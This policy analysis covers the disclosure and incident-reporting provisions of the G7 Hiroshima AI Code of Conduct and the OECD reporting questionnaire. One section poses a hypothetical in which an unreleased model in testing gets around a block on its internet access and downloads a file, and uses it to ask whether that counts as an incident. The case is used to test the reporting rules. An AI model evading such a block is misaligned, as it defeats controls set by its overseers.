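# Transparency Reports, Incident Sharing and Governance Disclosure under the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct

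## 2023: what the Code asks organisations to publish, share and disclose

On 30 October 2023, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* ("the Code"), a voluntary list of eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Three of the actions concern disclosure: publicly reporting what a system can and cannot do (Action 3), sharing information and reporting incidents (Action 4), and disclosing policies on governance and risk (Action 5).

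The Code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began at its May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, under Japan's presidency, to discuss the opportunities and risks of generative AI (*Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy). The Code's term "advanced AI systems" covers the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and generative AI systems. Universities, civil-society groups and public bodies may endorse the Code, as well as companies.

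The Code is voluntary. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders "welcome" it and call on developers to commit to applying it. The preamble describes the actions as steps for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". In *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles*, the European Commission described the Code as an international complement to the binding EU AI Act, which legislators had not yet finished. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) uses the usual term for such documents, "soft law", which may help a company manage its risks but cannot be enforced.

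Companies did not sign the Code as they had signed national pledges, as *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) notes and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) repeats a year and a half later. Some did express support. On the day the Code was published, the developer Inflection AI posted *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which lists and endorses all eleven actions. The G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 welcomed such declarations and included a plan for a public list of committed organisations.

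### Where the wording came from

Much of the Code's text is American in origin. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). About a week later, in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, the US secretaries of state and commerce, Blinken and Raimondo, announced that they would work through the Hiroshima Process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". They largely succeeded. That November the US ambassador for cyberspace, Nathaniel Fick, told senators that the Code "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition*, 2024).

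The G7 ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 listed ten possible principles, each one line long. By 13 October the governments had a fuller draft with eleven, and the European Commission opened a one-week survey on it. The final principles appeared on 30 October as the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, together with the Code, which repeats them and adds detail. Several survey respondents quoted the October draft, so readers can compare it with the final text. Most of the changes to the disclosure provisions in those last two weeks were small qualifications.

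### Action 3: public reports

Under Action 3, developers should publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". Developers usually call such a document a model card or system card, though "model report" is a plainer name. The G7's term can mislead because social media companies also publish "transparency reports", which, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), detail policy violations and government requests for user data. A report under Action 3 is tied to the release of a particular system.

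The Code has four examples of what goes into one:

- details of the evaluations for risks to safety, security, society and human rights;
- the system's capacities, and any limitations serious enough to affect where people should use it;
- a discussion and assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, carried out to judge whether it is fit to leave the development stage.

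All four items in Action 3's list come almost directly from the sixth White House commitment, which covers safety evaluations, limitations, societal effects and adversarial testing. The G7 added human rights and privacy, and put capacities into the list itself (the American text had them only in its heading). It also dropped the clause that limited reporting on dangerous capabilities to what companies could responsibly publish. Action 3 hardly needs that clause, because it begins the list with "for example" and so presents every item only as an example.

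The scope changed more. The July commitments applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the reference points, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 and owe no report. The second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) of September, moved the reference point to each company's own best model. The G7 used neither test. It also wrote of "releases" where the Americans had "public releases", which on a literal reading brings in a system that only selected customers can use. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, had objected to the wider scope before publication: SIIA (2023) asked the G7 to adopt the White House definition, so as not to catch technology with a lower level of risk. (It quoted the July definition, which the White House had by then replaced.)

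*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* gives a rough measure of how much more the Code covers, though for the Code as a whole rather than Action 3 alone. It compares the transparency requirements in several government policies with its own indicators, and finds twelve matches in the Code, nine in Canada's voluntary code and seven in the White House commitments. The Code's lead over the White House commitments is nearly all in "downstream" matters, such as how a developer distributes a model and what people may do with it, where it has five matches to their one. Neither has any matches on "upstream" matters, meaning the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. The G7's Guiding Principles support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", but the corresponding action in the Code lists transparency only as one of the measures that good data management "could include".

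Under the last part of Action 3, reports should be clear enough for deployers (organisations that use a model in their own services) and users to interpret the system's output and use it properly. Developers should also support the reports with technical documentation and keep them up to date. This goes further than in July, when the companies had only acknowledged that users should understand what a system can do. It is weaker than the October draft, however, because the final text adds "as appropriate and relevant" to the sentence about deployers and users. *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, by Davies for the civil-society group Connected by Data, had proposed a stronger requirement, under which developers would have to verify that users have understood a system before any liability for misuse passes to those users.

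### Action 4: sharing information and reporting incidents

Action 4 asks organisations to work towards "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with other developers, the rest of industry, governments, civil society and academia. The information includes evaluation reports and details of security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get round a system's safeguards. Organisations should also set up or join mechanisms for developing shared standards and good practice.

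The Code's phrase "work towards" was already in the July White House commitment, which opens with "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and in the September ministers' draft. Davies objected to the phrase as a dilution and asked for a commitment to share. The Code is weaker than the White House text on forums, because it says organisations "should" establish or join "a forum or mechanism", whereas in July the companies "commit to" doing so. Four of them soon did so. Ee and O'Brien recount in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement.

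The G7 itself added the reference to incidents. It appears in neither the White House commitments nor the ministers' one-line principle of 7 September, but it is in the draft of 13 October, so it was added during those five weeks. Action 4 has the word "incidents" in its heading but not in its text, where every concrete item is about risks, capabilities or documentation. An issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum treats the two halves of the heading as different activities. Information sharing can be informal and continuous, on terms the parties settle between themselves, while incident reporting is a formal notification. Action 4 puts both under a single "work towards", and the details that follow fit only information sharing.

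Action 2, on risks after deployment, covers incident records and uses the Code's mildest verb: organisations "are further encouraged to maintain appropriate documentation of reported incidents". An organisation can hardly report incidents it has not recorded, so the reporting in Action 4 depends on record-keeping that Action 2 only encourages. Davies had asked for Action 2 to make public disclosure of incidents mandatory, but it does not.

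Industry worried about sharing too much. In its answer to the Commission's survey, the consultancy EY (2023) warned that businesses can be reluctant to share vulnerabilities widely, and suggested exchanges within peer groups or confidential reports to a trusted expert body. SIIA wanted the G7 to copy a caveat from the September version of the White House commitments, under which companies share information consistently with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. It also listed national security, trade secrets and intellectual property as competing needs. The Code, published six days after SIIA's letter, includes one such caveat, which the Guiding Principles lack: "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." It is unknown whether the letter influenced this addition. The sentence is narrower than what SIIA wanted, though a company that counts its trade secrets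 as intellectual property could apply it broadly.

The Code also adds sentences, absent from the Guiding Principles, on sharing relevant information with the public and with public authorities. Only the sentence on authorities is qualified by "as appropriate", so on a strict reading developers have a firmer responsibility to inform the public than to inform authorities, though this is probably an accident of drafting.

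### Action 5: governance and risk policies

Action 5 has no close precedent in the White House text. The nearest provision is a promise, within the red-teaming commitment, to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures. The September ministers' draft referred to "risk management plans and mitigation measures", which by October had become a provision about how an organisation runs itself.

The Code asks organisations to develop, implement and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks, including how they identify, assess and address risks and who is responsible for what. It also asks them to disclose "where appropriate" their privacy policies, covering personal data, user prompts and system outputs. The Code goes beyond the Guiding Principles by asking organisations to update the policies regularly and train staff to know their duties and the organisation's risk practices. The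 October draft said the processes for evaluating and mitigating risk should run "throughout the AI lifecycle", and the final version also added "where feasible".

Under Action 5, organisations disclose a policy, but they need not show that they followed it or report what they found by applying it. Action 5 also doesn't specify what a developer should do when a model becomes dangerous. A developer could satisfy it with a page on committees and training. The UK government was more specific that same autumn. Before its AI Safety Summit in November, it asked leading companies to set out their policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", meaning how a company manages risk as its models grow more capable.

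### How firm the wording is

The table sets the operative words of the Code beside those of July.

| Task | White House, July 2023 | The Code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each significant release | "commit to publish" | "should include publishing" |
| Join a forum or mechanism | "commit to establish or join" | "should establish or join" |
| Share information on risks | "work toward" | "work towards", "as appropriate" |
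| Report incidents | absent | "work towards" |
| Document incidents | absent | "encouraged" (Action 2) |
| Disclose governance policies | "commit to publicly disclosing" red-teaming and safety procedures only | "are expected to establish and disclose" |
| Train staff in risk practices | absent | "should" |

The Code still uses the verb "commit" in Action 1, where organisations "commit to devote attention" to a list of risks in testing, and in Action 8, on research. It does not use the verb in Actions 3, 4 or 5. So the G7 asked for disclosure from more organisations, about more systems and on more subjects than the White House had, but asked less firmly. The wider reach may explain the weaker wording, since governments writing for every developer in the world can only recommend what seven companies can promise in their own name.

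The three provisions use their strongest wording, "are expected to", for governance policies, which are the easiest to publish, and their weakest for incidents, which are the most awkward. All three are subject to a "risk-based approach", under which effort should be in proportion to risk. SIIA complained that this term had no agreed meaning and recommended a reference to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The final text mentions "a risk management framework" but doesn't name one.

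### What the text leaves open

**Significant releases.** The Code sets no threshold for significance, whether in computing power, capability or number of users. A new flagship model is clearly significant, but it is less clear whether a cheaper version of it is, or an old model that gains the ability to run code or is retrained under the same name. The White House test was crude, but it did settle such cases.

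The Code's only guide to what counts as **meaningful information** is its purpose, which is to let deployers and users interpret the output. A short document in ordinary language suits that purpose, but red-teaming results are most useful to specialists, who will want methods and numbers, so one report may not serve both audiences. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* calls government policies of this sort vague and proposes precise indicators to make them more specific. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* later published consolidated reports on developers' disclosures, subject to the developers' validation, and called them "rudimentary" versions of what the G7 and the White House had in mind.

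**Incidents.** EY asked for a definition of the word, and of "advanced AI system" as well. The Code has none for incidents. Action 2 lists vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse side by side, which suggests that an incident is something distinct from the other three, but whether it requires actual harm, or whether a narrow escape inside the laboratory would count, is anyone's guess. (The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation that assisted the G7 throughout, published a definition later.)

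Under the Code, developers publish model reports for the public and share incident reports with "industry, governments, civil society, and academia", but the Code names no authority, inbox or form for receiving incident reports. The UK government, by contrast, identified a specific reader for model reporting when it wrote that such reporting should increase "government visibility into frontier AI development". The Code also sets no deadlines, so a developer could publish its model report months after a release, or disclose an incident a year after it happened, and still comply with the text.

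The Guiding Principles apply to everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The Code applies to developers, although its actions also cover deployment and use. SIIA pointed out that some duties in the draft make sense only for developers and others only for deployers. Actions 3 to 5 give little guidance on which reports a company should write when it builds a product on another company's model.

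In the Code's preamble, the governments promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to hold organisations accountable, but didn't say what these would be. The Commission's survey had offered respondents four options: monitoring by an internationally trusted organisation, monitoring by national bodies, self-assessment, or no monitoring. EY favoured combining self-assessment with outside assessment, and independent verification for some of the riskiest systems. The G7 ministers left the choice for 2024, when they would develop a proposal in consultation with the OECD.

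## 2024 to early 2025: turning the provisions into questions and defining an incident

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024 and inherited the unfinished work of monitoring the Code. The digital ministers met in Verona and Trento that March and issued the *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), better known as the Trento Declaration. In an annex, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, they agreed to introduce "appropriate tools and mechanisms" for monitoring how organisations apply the Code, with support from the OECD. They wanted to make developers more accountable and to find out what impact the Code has and whether it works.

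The result was a questionnaire in which organisations describe their own practices. The OECD publishes the answers. This is close to the self-assessment option in the Commission's 2023 survey, with an international organisation as host. The questionnaire can serve accountability, within limits, but it is a poor way to measure the Code's effect because no question covers what an organisation has changed since the Code appeared.

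### The pilot and the launch

A task force of seventeen organisations informed the draft, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Most were companies that might later have to fill it in, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. The few others included SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management.

The OECD then tried out the draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, ranging from large technology companies to start-ups, universities and consultancies that audit AI systems. None came from France or Italy, although both countries had members on the task force. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) counts their requests:

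- Fourteen wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions.
- Thirteen wanted freer formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
- Nine wanted explanations of ambiguous terms, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
- Six wanted a closer fit with other voluntary commitments, such as those of the White House.
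- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these were worried about confidential information.

The OECD doesn't say who made the requests behind these counts, so an outsider can't tell whether developers or the consultants who would audit them asked for definitions. The G7 kept the pilot answers secret to encourage candour, but planned to make all later answers public. Participants had suggested letting organisations choose to release only aggregate results.

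The Italian presidency announced the finished version on 23 December 2024, and the OECD launched it on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies, listed in the launch announcement (OECD, 2025), had already pledged to complete it, with the first reports due by 15 April. Seven were Japanese and six American. Meta and Mistral AI, which had both sat on the task force, were not on the list.

### Where each provision went

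The pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had a separate block of questions for each action, placed under the relevant text of the Code. Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven thematic sections, whose headings give the actions only by number. The thematic arrangement cut some of the repetition, but anyone who wants to know how a company applies Action 4 has to look in four sections.

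| Provision | Main questions in version 1 | What the respondent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Action 3: model reports | 3a | Which releases are significant, and how much detail to give |
| Action 4: sharing information on risks | 3b, 4e | What to share, with whom and how soon |
| Action 4: incidents | 1d, 4d, 4e, 4f | What counts as an incident |
| Action 5: governance and risk policies | 3c, 4a, 4b, 4c | Which policies to describe, and how fully |

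**Question 3a** covers most of Action 3. The respondent says whether it publishes clear reports "and/or technical documentation" on its systems, how often it updates them, and how they reflect new significant releases. It then says which items its public documents include, from a list that is essentially the Code's own set of examples. This is more precise than the Code, which gives the items only as examples, because an omission in 3a should be visible. The OECD also adjusted the items. It asks for the "details and results" of safety evaluations, where the Code mentions only details, but it accepts red-teaming "or other testing".

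The pilot form presented the same list as tick-boxes, each with room for a comment. In version 1, respondents write free text, so they can praise their model cards at length without addressing each item. This makes the answers harder to compare, although the OECD promised "comparable information" at the launch. Because 3a does not concern any particular model, a developer could also describe its usual practice accurately even if it had released its latest system without a model report.

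In one question, 3d, the OECD goes further than the Code by asking about the sources of training data and of data annotation (the labelling, often done by people, that prepares data for training). The Code barely covers either subject. The question still includes the usual qualifier "as appropriate".

Action 4 is spread across several questions. Question 3b covers the results of risk evaluations and how the organisation shares them. Question 1d, the only one in the form with a plain yes-or-no answer, covers whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. Question 4d, which comes from Action 2, covers whether the organisation keeps internal records of how it dealt with reported incidents. Question 4e covers sharing information on "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks, and misuse", and 4f covers sharing information on incidents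 again, so the merging did not remove all the repetition.

Public reporting of incidents became less prominent between the two versions. The pilot had a separate, compulsory yes-or-no question about it. In version 1 it is the last of three questions in 4f, after whether the organisation shares incident information with "relevant other stakeholders" and how, and all three share one text box. The OECD doesn't ask how many incidents an organisation had or what happened, so a company with fifty incidents could give the same answers as one with none.

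The questions for **Action 5** are more orderly. They cover privacy policies (3c), how the organisation has "embedded" risk management in its governance and when it updates its policies (4a), staff training (4b), and whether it communicates its risk policies to users or the public (4c). The pilot version asked more directly which policies the organisation had. It also invited links to "responsible scaling policies", an early name for frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Version 1 does not ask for these, so a developer without such a framework can answer 4a to 4c in full without disclosing that it lacks one.

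The nine participants who wanted definitions did not get them. Version 1 leaves "advanced AI systems" and "incidents" undefined. For "unreasonable risks", the OECD instead asks each organisation in question 1a how it defines the term. This approach has some merit because the answers show how developers think, but it gives up on a common standard.

### What the OECD checks

An organisation must answer every question and confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work. The OECD "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the page for its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which dates from the questionnaire's revision in 2026.

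The OECD publishes the submissions in full and displays participants' names and logos under a "HAIP Brand". The rules are clear that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code, but a customer who hasn't read them may well assume otherwise on seeing a logo on an OECD website.

Organisations can lose their listing for reasons that include failing to report for more than a year, ignoring a request for further information, giving information that is not accurate to the best of their knowledge, and acting in a way that is "not in line with" their submission. The annual duty looks firmer than it did in February 2025, when the OECD said organisations were "welcome" to update their reports each year. The OECD doesn't check the substance of the reports itself, so it would probably need a journalist, a regulator, a former employee or someone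 else to bring it evidence before it could remove an organisation for inaccurate answers or for conduct that departs from them.

### The OECD's definition of an incident

The OECD had published a definition of an incident two months before the pilot began, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper draws on a review of more than thirty standards, laws and other frameworks, and on the draft EU AI Act. It divides events by whether harm has happened.

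An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
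- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

A **serious AI incident** involves a death or a more severe form of these harms. Disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is serious, and note that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

An **AI hazard** is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Hazards include near misses and can arise at any stage of a system's life, including training. The Code left open whether a near miss in the laboratory counts as an incident, and these definitions classify it as a hazard instead.

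The distinction between an incident and a hazard depends on whether harm has occurred, not on how dangerous the system is. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material, which can be an incident before anyone has used the model. If a test shows that an unreleased model could help someone attack a power grid, that is only a hazard, though most people would find it more alarming.

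The same OECD team then designed a form for reporting such events. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including the OECD's classification of AI systems and its portal on product recalls. They kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four resources, and they added the other nineteen to fill gaps.

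Only seven of the 29 are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so the form also covers events that caused no harm. The date, the system's name and its developer are all optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a member of the public may not know which model was behind a service. It would be strange in a developer's report on its own model, and Perset and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to ask more of those with "privileged access".

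Their difficulty is common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that the literature on AI governance broadly supports incident reporting, but that the proposals conflict in their designs and goals. A public database for spotting trends needs many short reports, while a regulator trying to prevent a repeat needs a few detailed ones.

Governments approved the 29-criteria framework on 13 December 2024, ten days before the Italian presidency announced that the questionnaire on the Code was ready. The OECD worked on both, but version 1 of the questionnaire contains neither the definitions nor the criteria, and Perset and colleagues mention how the two fit together only as a subject for future work. If 4f had included a one-line reference to the definitions, every respondent would have known what "incident" meant.

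### An example: a model evades a safeguard in testing

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a programming task and blocks its internet access. The model gets around the block, downloads a file and finishes the task. The testers notice and close the gap, and nobody is harmed.

This isn't an incident under the OECD definitions, because the download caused none of the listed harms. It may be a hazard, because Perset and Aranda count risks as hazards so far as they could lead to incidents, and a released model that gets round its restrictions could plausibly cause damage. If the block was a dummy and the model was too weak to do harm anywhere, even the term "hazard" would be hard to justify.

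The Code is worded less clearly. Under Action 4, the information that organisations should share includes "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards across the AI lifecycle". In OECD usage, AI actors are people and organisations, though a reader in 2026 might easily take the term to mean an AI that acts. Perset and Aranda, for example, write that AI actors need common terms to discuss the failures of AI systems, which treats the actors and the systems as separate. The G7 uses the phrase in the same way in the title of its *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which cover those who design, develop, deploy, provide and use AI.

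The narrower reading is the better one, so the phrase probably doesn't cover what a model does on its own initiative. Where the drafters of Action 1 meant models, they wrote "models". The wider reading does have some support. The G7 governments had the conduct of models in mind when they wrote the Code, because the risks in Action 1 include models "making copies of themselves" and training other models. The words "across the AI lifecycle" also cover the period before release, when there are no outside users to attempt anything, but employees or contractors can try to get round safeguards then.

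Action 4 covers evaluation reports, safety risks and dangerous "unintended capabilities" as well as incidents, and the ability to get past a safeguard fits all three. The developer in the example should therefore share what it found, "as appropriate", whatever "AI actors" means. It can still reasonably deny that it had an *incident* to report. The Code doesn't adopt the OECD's definition, which came seven months later, but a developer that wanted a narrow meaning could cite the OECD as a highly respected source for one.

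In version 1, the event would be relevant to 3b, as the result of an evaluation, and perhaps to 4e, as a vulnerability or an emerging risk. The developer could leave it out of 4f. Even in 3b, the developer would only have to describe how it usually shares such results, not report this one. The pilot form reproduced the disputed phrase with the rest of Action 4, but version 1 drops it and has no question on circumventing safeguards. The developer could record the event as a hazard on the 29-criteria form, with the steps to reproduce it, but neither the Code nor the questionnaire contains an instruction to do so.

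### Proposals for a more precise Code

While the OECD was revising the questionnaire, Habuka and Socol de la Osa argued that the Code itself needed to be more specific to be more useful in practice. They wanted the G7 to add a glossary, or at least a method for identifying the systems the Code covers. Possible criteria for an "advanced" system include the amount of computation, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output it handles.

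For Action 3 they proposed a standard format for transparency reports, so that companies could disclose the same information in every country. They based it on the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. For Action 4 they proposed a clear format for sharing incidents, covering security breaches, biases and unintended consequences "observed in deployed AI systems". That wording would exclude the model in the example above, which was never deployed. For risk management, which bears on Action 5, they suggested standard policies based on existing frameworks, such as NIST's or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and risk categories like those in the EU AI Act. They also wanted certification for high-risk advanced systems and repeated audits.

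Version 1 took a small step towards the standard report format with the list in 3a, but it has no glossary, risk categories or incident format, and the OECD's rules expressly disclaim certification. Certification and audits would be expensive and might deter volunteers, and most of the pilot participants had asked for a shorter exercise. A glossary, by contrast, would have cost companies nothing. Nine of the twenty participants had asked for explanations of key terms, and the OECD had already written the entry for "incident".

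## 2025: what organisations disclosed in the first round

Nineteen organisations had answered the OECD's questionnaire by 23 April 2025, and six more did so before the end of the year, according to the dates on the OECD's list of submissions. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the first nineteen, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Amazon followed on 31 October. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI did not report. No organisations from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, three of the G7's seven countries, took part in the first round.

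In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues count nine Japanese and seven American organisations among the first 24 to report. One of the 24 was a preparatory school in South Korea. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. Fewer than half of the seventeen organisations on the task force that helped shape the questionnaire filled it in.

### How researchers studied the answers

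The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, covers the twenty submissions available by then. It groups the reported practices by the questionnaire's seven themes. The OECD, which also runs the questionnaire, doesn't verify the answers, so the report describes what organisations say they do.

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), the Japanese academics Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed the people who wrote the answers at eleven of the first nineteen organisations. The interviews took place in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven of the companies were Japanese and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves rather than their employers. On 3 June most of them met officials and academics at the University of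 Tokyo to discuss the results. Anthropic was among the eight organisations that the academics approached but didn't interview.

Bogen and colleagues worked for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. They read 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or watched the questionnaire. Unlike the other two teams, they sought out organisations that had not taken part. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample is not representative. Researchers were the largest group. They disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all give Brookings unrestricted donations, but their study is the most critical of the three.

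### What the answers contain

On Action 3, disclosure differed mainly by type of customer. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of its study, companies that serve consumers publish model cards or system cards, while companies that supply other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. One reason Ema and colleagues heard is that suppliers have documents ready for their clients but are less used to explaining themselves to the public.

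A contract may well give a client everything it needs to interpret a model's output, which is the purpose Action 3 gives for reporting. But it is not a public report, so researchers and companies choosing between suppliers will not see it.

The answers on Actions 4 and 5 were less detailed. Bogen and colleagues found that most responses, even the relatively detailed ones, "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most also didn't distinguish existing governance practices from planned or piloted ones, so readers often can't tell whether a process exists yet. The questionnaire's wording contributed to the lack of detail, because many questions take the form "Does your organization do X?", which respondents can answer without saying how.

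The OECD was more positive, reporting incident response plans and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures". However, the questionnaire has no question about what went wrong, so the OECD could have found little more than stated willingness.

Disclosures on Action 5 also varied by type of organisation. Telecoms operators and IT firms placed AI under their existing ethics committees, security rules and legal reviews, and wrote little about risks specific to the most capable models. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail but wrote little about governance.

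The table below shows how three leading developers answered the central questions. It draws on Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Google's submission.

| Question | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which releases get a model report (3a) | "each model release" | Model cards and technical reports appear "regularly"; an annual report covers progress across releases | "typically" those that advance the frontier or bring new risks |
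| How risk management fits into governance (4a) | Public benefit corporation; Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsibility and Safety Council; Frontier Safety Framework | Board committee on safety and security; Preparedness Framework |
| Whether it reports incidents publicly (4f) | No direct answer | Yes, on a company blog and the status page for Google Cloud | Yes, "when appropriate", for incidents with broader impact |

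All three leading developers referred to their frontier safety frameworks, although version 1 doesn't ask for them. Their answers about incidents are weaker than those about governance, and none gives a number of incidents. Google refers to a cloud status page, which suggests that respondents may count ordinary service outages when "incident" isn't defined. OpenAI gives the fullest account of record-keeping. It logs significant incidents, analyses their root causes and keeps the records for audits, but it shares what it learns with "relevant internal teams" and decides case by case how much to tell anyone else.

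### Anthropic's submission and the argument about links

Anthropic's submission is ten pages long, compared with 60 for Microsoft's, according to Bogen and colleagues. It is short because 36 of its 39 answers direct the reader to the Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website. The three exceptions are the answers to the yes-or-no question on using incident reports, the question on staff training, and the question on how users know they are dealing with an AI.

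The last part of question 4f is whether the organisation reports incident-related information publicly. Anthropic names a section of the hub on "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats" and adds that it has signed an agreement with other developers, but it does not answer yes or no. The reader has to find the section and work out the answer, then do the same for the next question. Anthropic's answer on model reports is better because it states directly that its public documents include every item on the OECD's list.

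About a third of the 24 submissions used links extensively. Bogen and colleagues object that this makes organisations harder to compare, because the information is spread over many websites in many formats, and makes changes over time harder to trace. An OECD submission is dated, but a linked web page can change or disappear, so an answer from April 2025 may end up pointing to text written later. They also find it ironic that the largest developers, which have the most capacity to answer in detail, may give less detail and send readers to documents the developers control.

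There is still a reasonable case for linking. A developer that answers to several governments and voluntary schemes has to describe the same practices many times, and keeping one page up to date is less likely to produce contradictions than maintaining several copies. The questionnaire was supposed to reduce duplication, and many pilot participants had wanted freer formatting, including hyperlinks. Such a page can also be more current than a submission that the company revises once a year.

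These advantages come from having the page, so Anthropic would still have had them if it had also copied the relevant paragraphs into the form. Bogen and colleagues recommend copying the text and adding a short explanation beside any link that remains. This takes little extra work for a company that has already written the text.

### Flexibility, comparability and scoring

Submissions were hard to compare partly because of their links, but also because the questionnaire has no page limit and organisations could choose whether to describe one model or the whole company. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practice, ten covered both that and particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote as developers, six as deployers, and the rest took some other approach. Hersey (2025, *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*) also attributed part of the wide variation between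 submissions to the unstructured form.

Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had been unsure what some questions meant or how much detail to give. Some of the variation was deliberate, however, because the interviewees had written for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own staff. A supplier writing for its clients' engineers and a company writing for students looking for jobs will produce different documents even if their practices are identical.

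Some interviewees valued the vagueness of the term "advanced AI systems", which let companies take part even if they worked with small language models or built on other developers' open-weight models. A strict form might have excluded these companies or left them writing "not applicable" in many sections. The Canadian firm TELUS Digital wrote this for several sections even on the existing form.

The sharpest disagreement was about scoring. At the June meeting Ema and colleagues presented a set of evaluation criteria with a sample ranking, and "some participants expressed strong concerns and objections", fearing that rankings would discourage companies from taking part. The OECD later attributed the objection to "participants" in general, and added that ranking could penalise honesty, because a company that admits a weakness would score below one that keeps quiet. The academics accepted the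 point and cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. They concluded that it might be better to keep quality assurance and external audits separate from the questionnaire.

The worry about honesty is serious for any scheme that relies on unverified answers. But the objectors had an interest in the outcome. Most of the interviewees were at the meeting, and the ranking would have covered their own employers. Ema and colleagues list officials and academics among the others present, but no customers or civil-society groups, who might have favoured a ranking. According to Bogen and colleagues, companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps, but a company with good practices gains little from reporting if outsiders can't distinguish it from its competitors.

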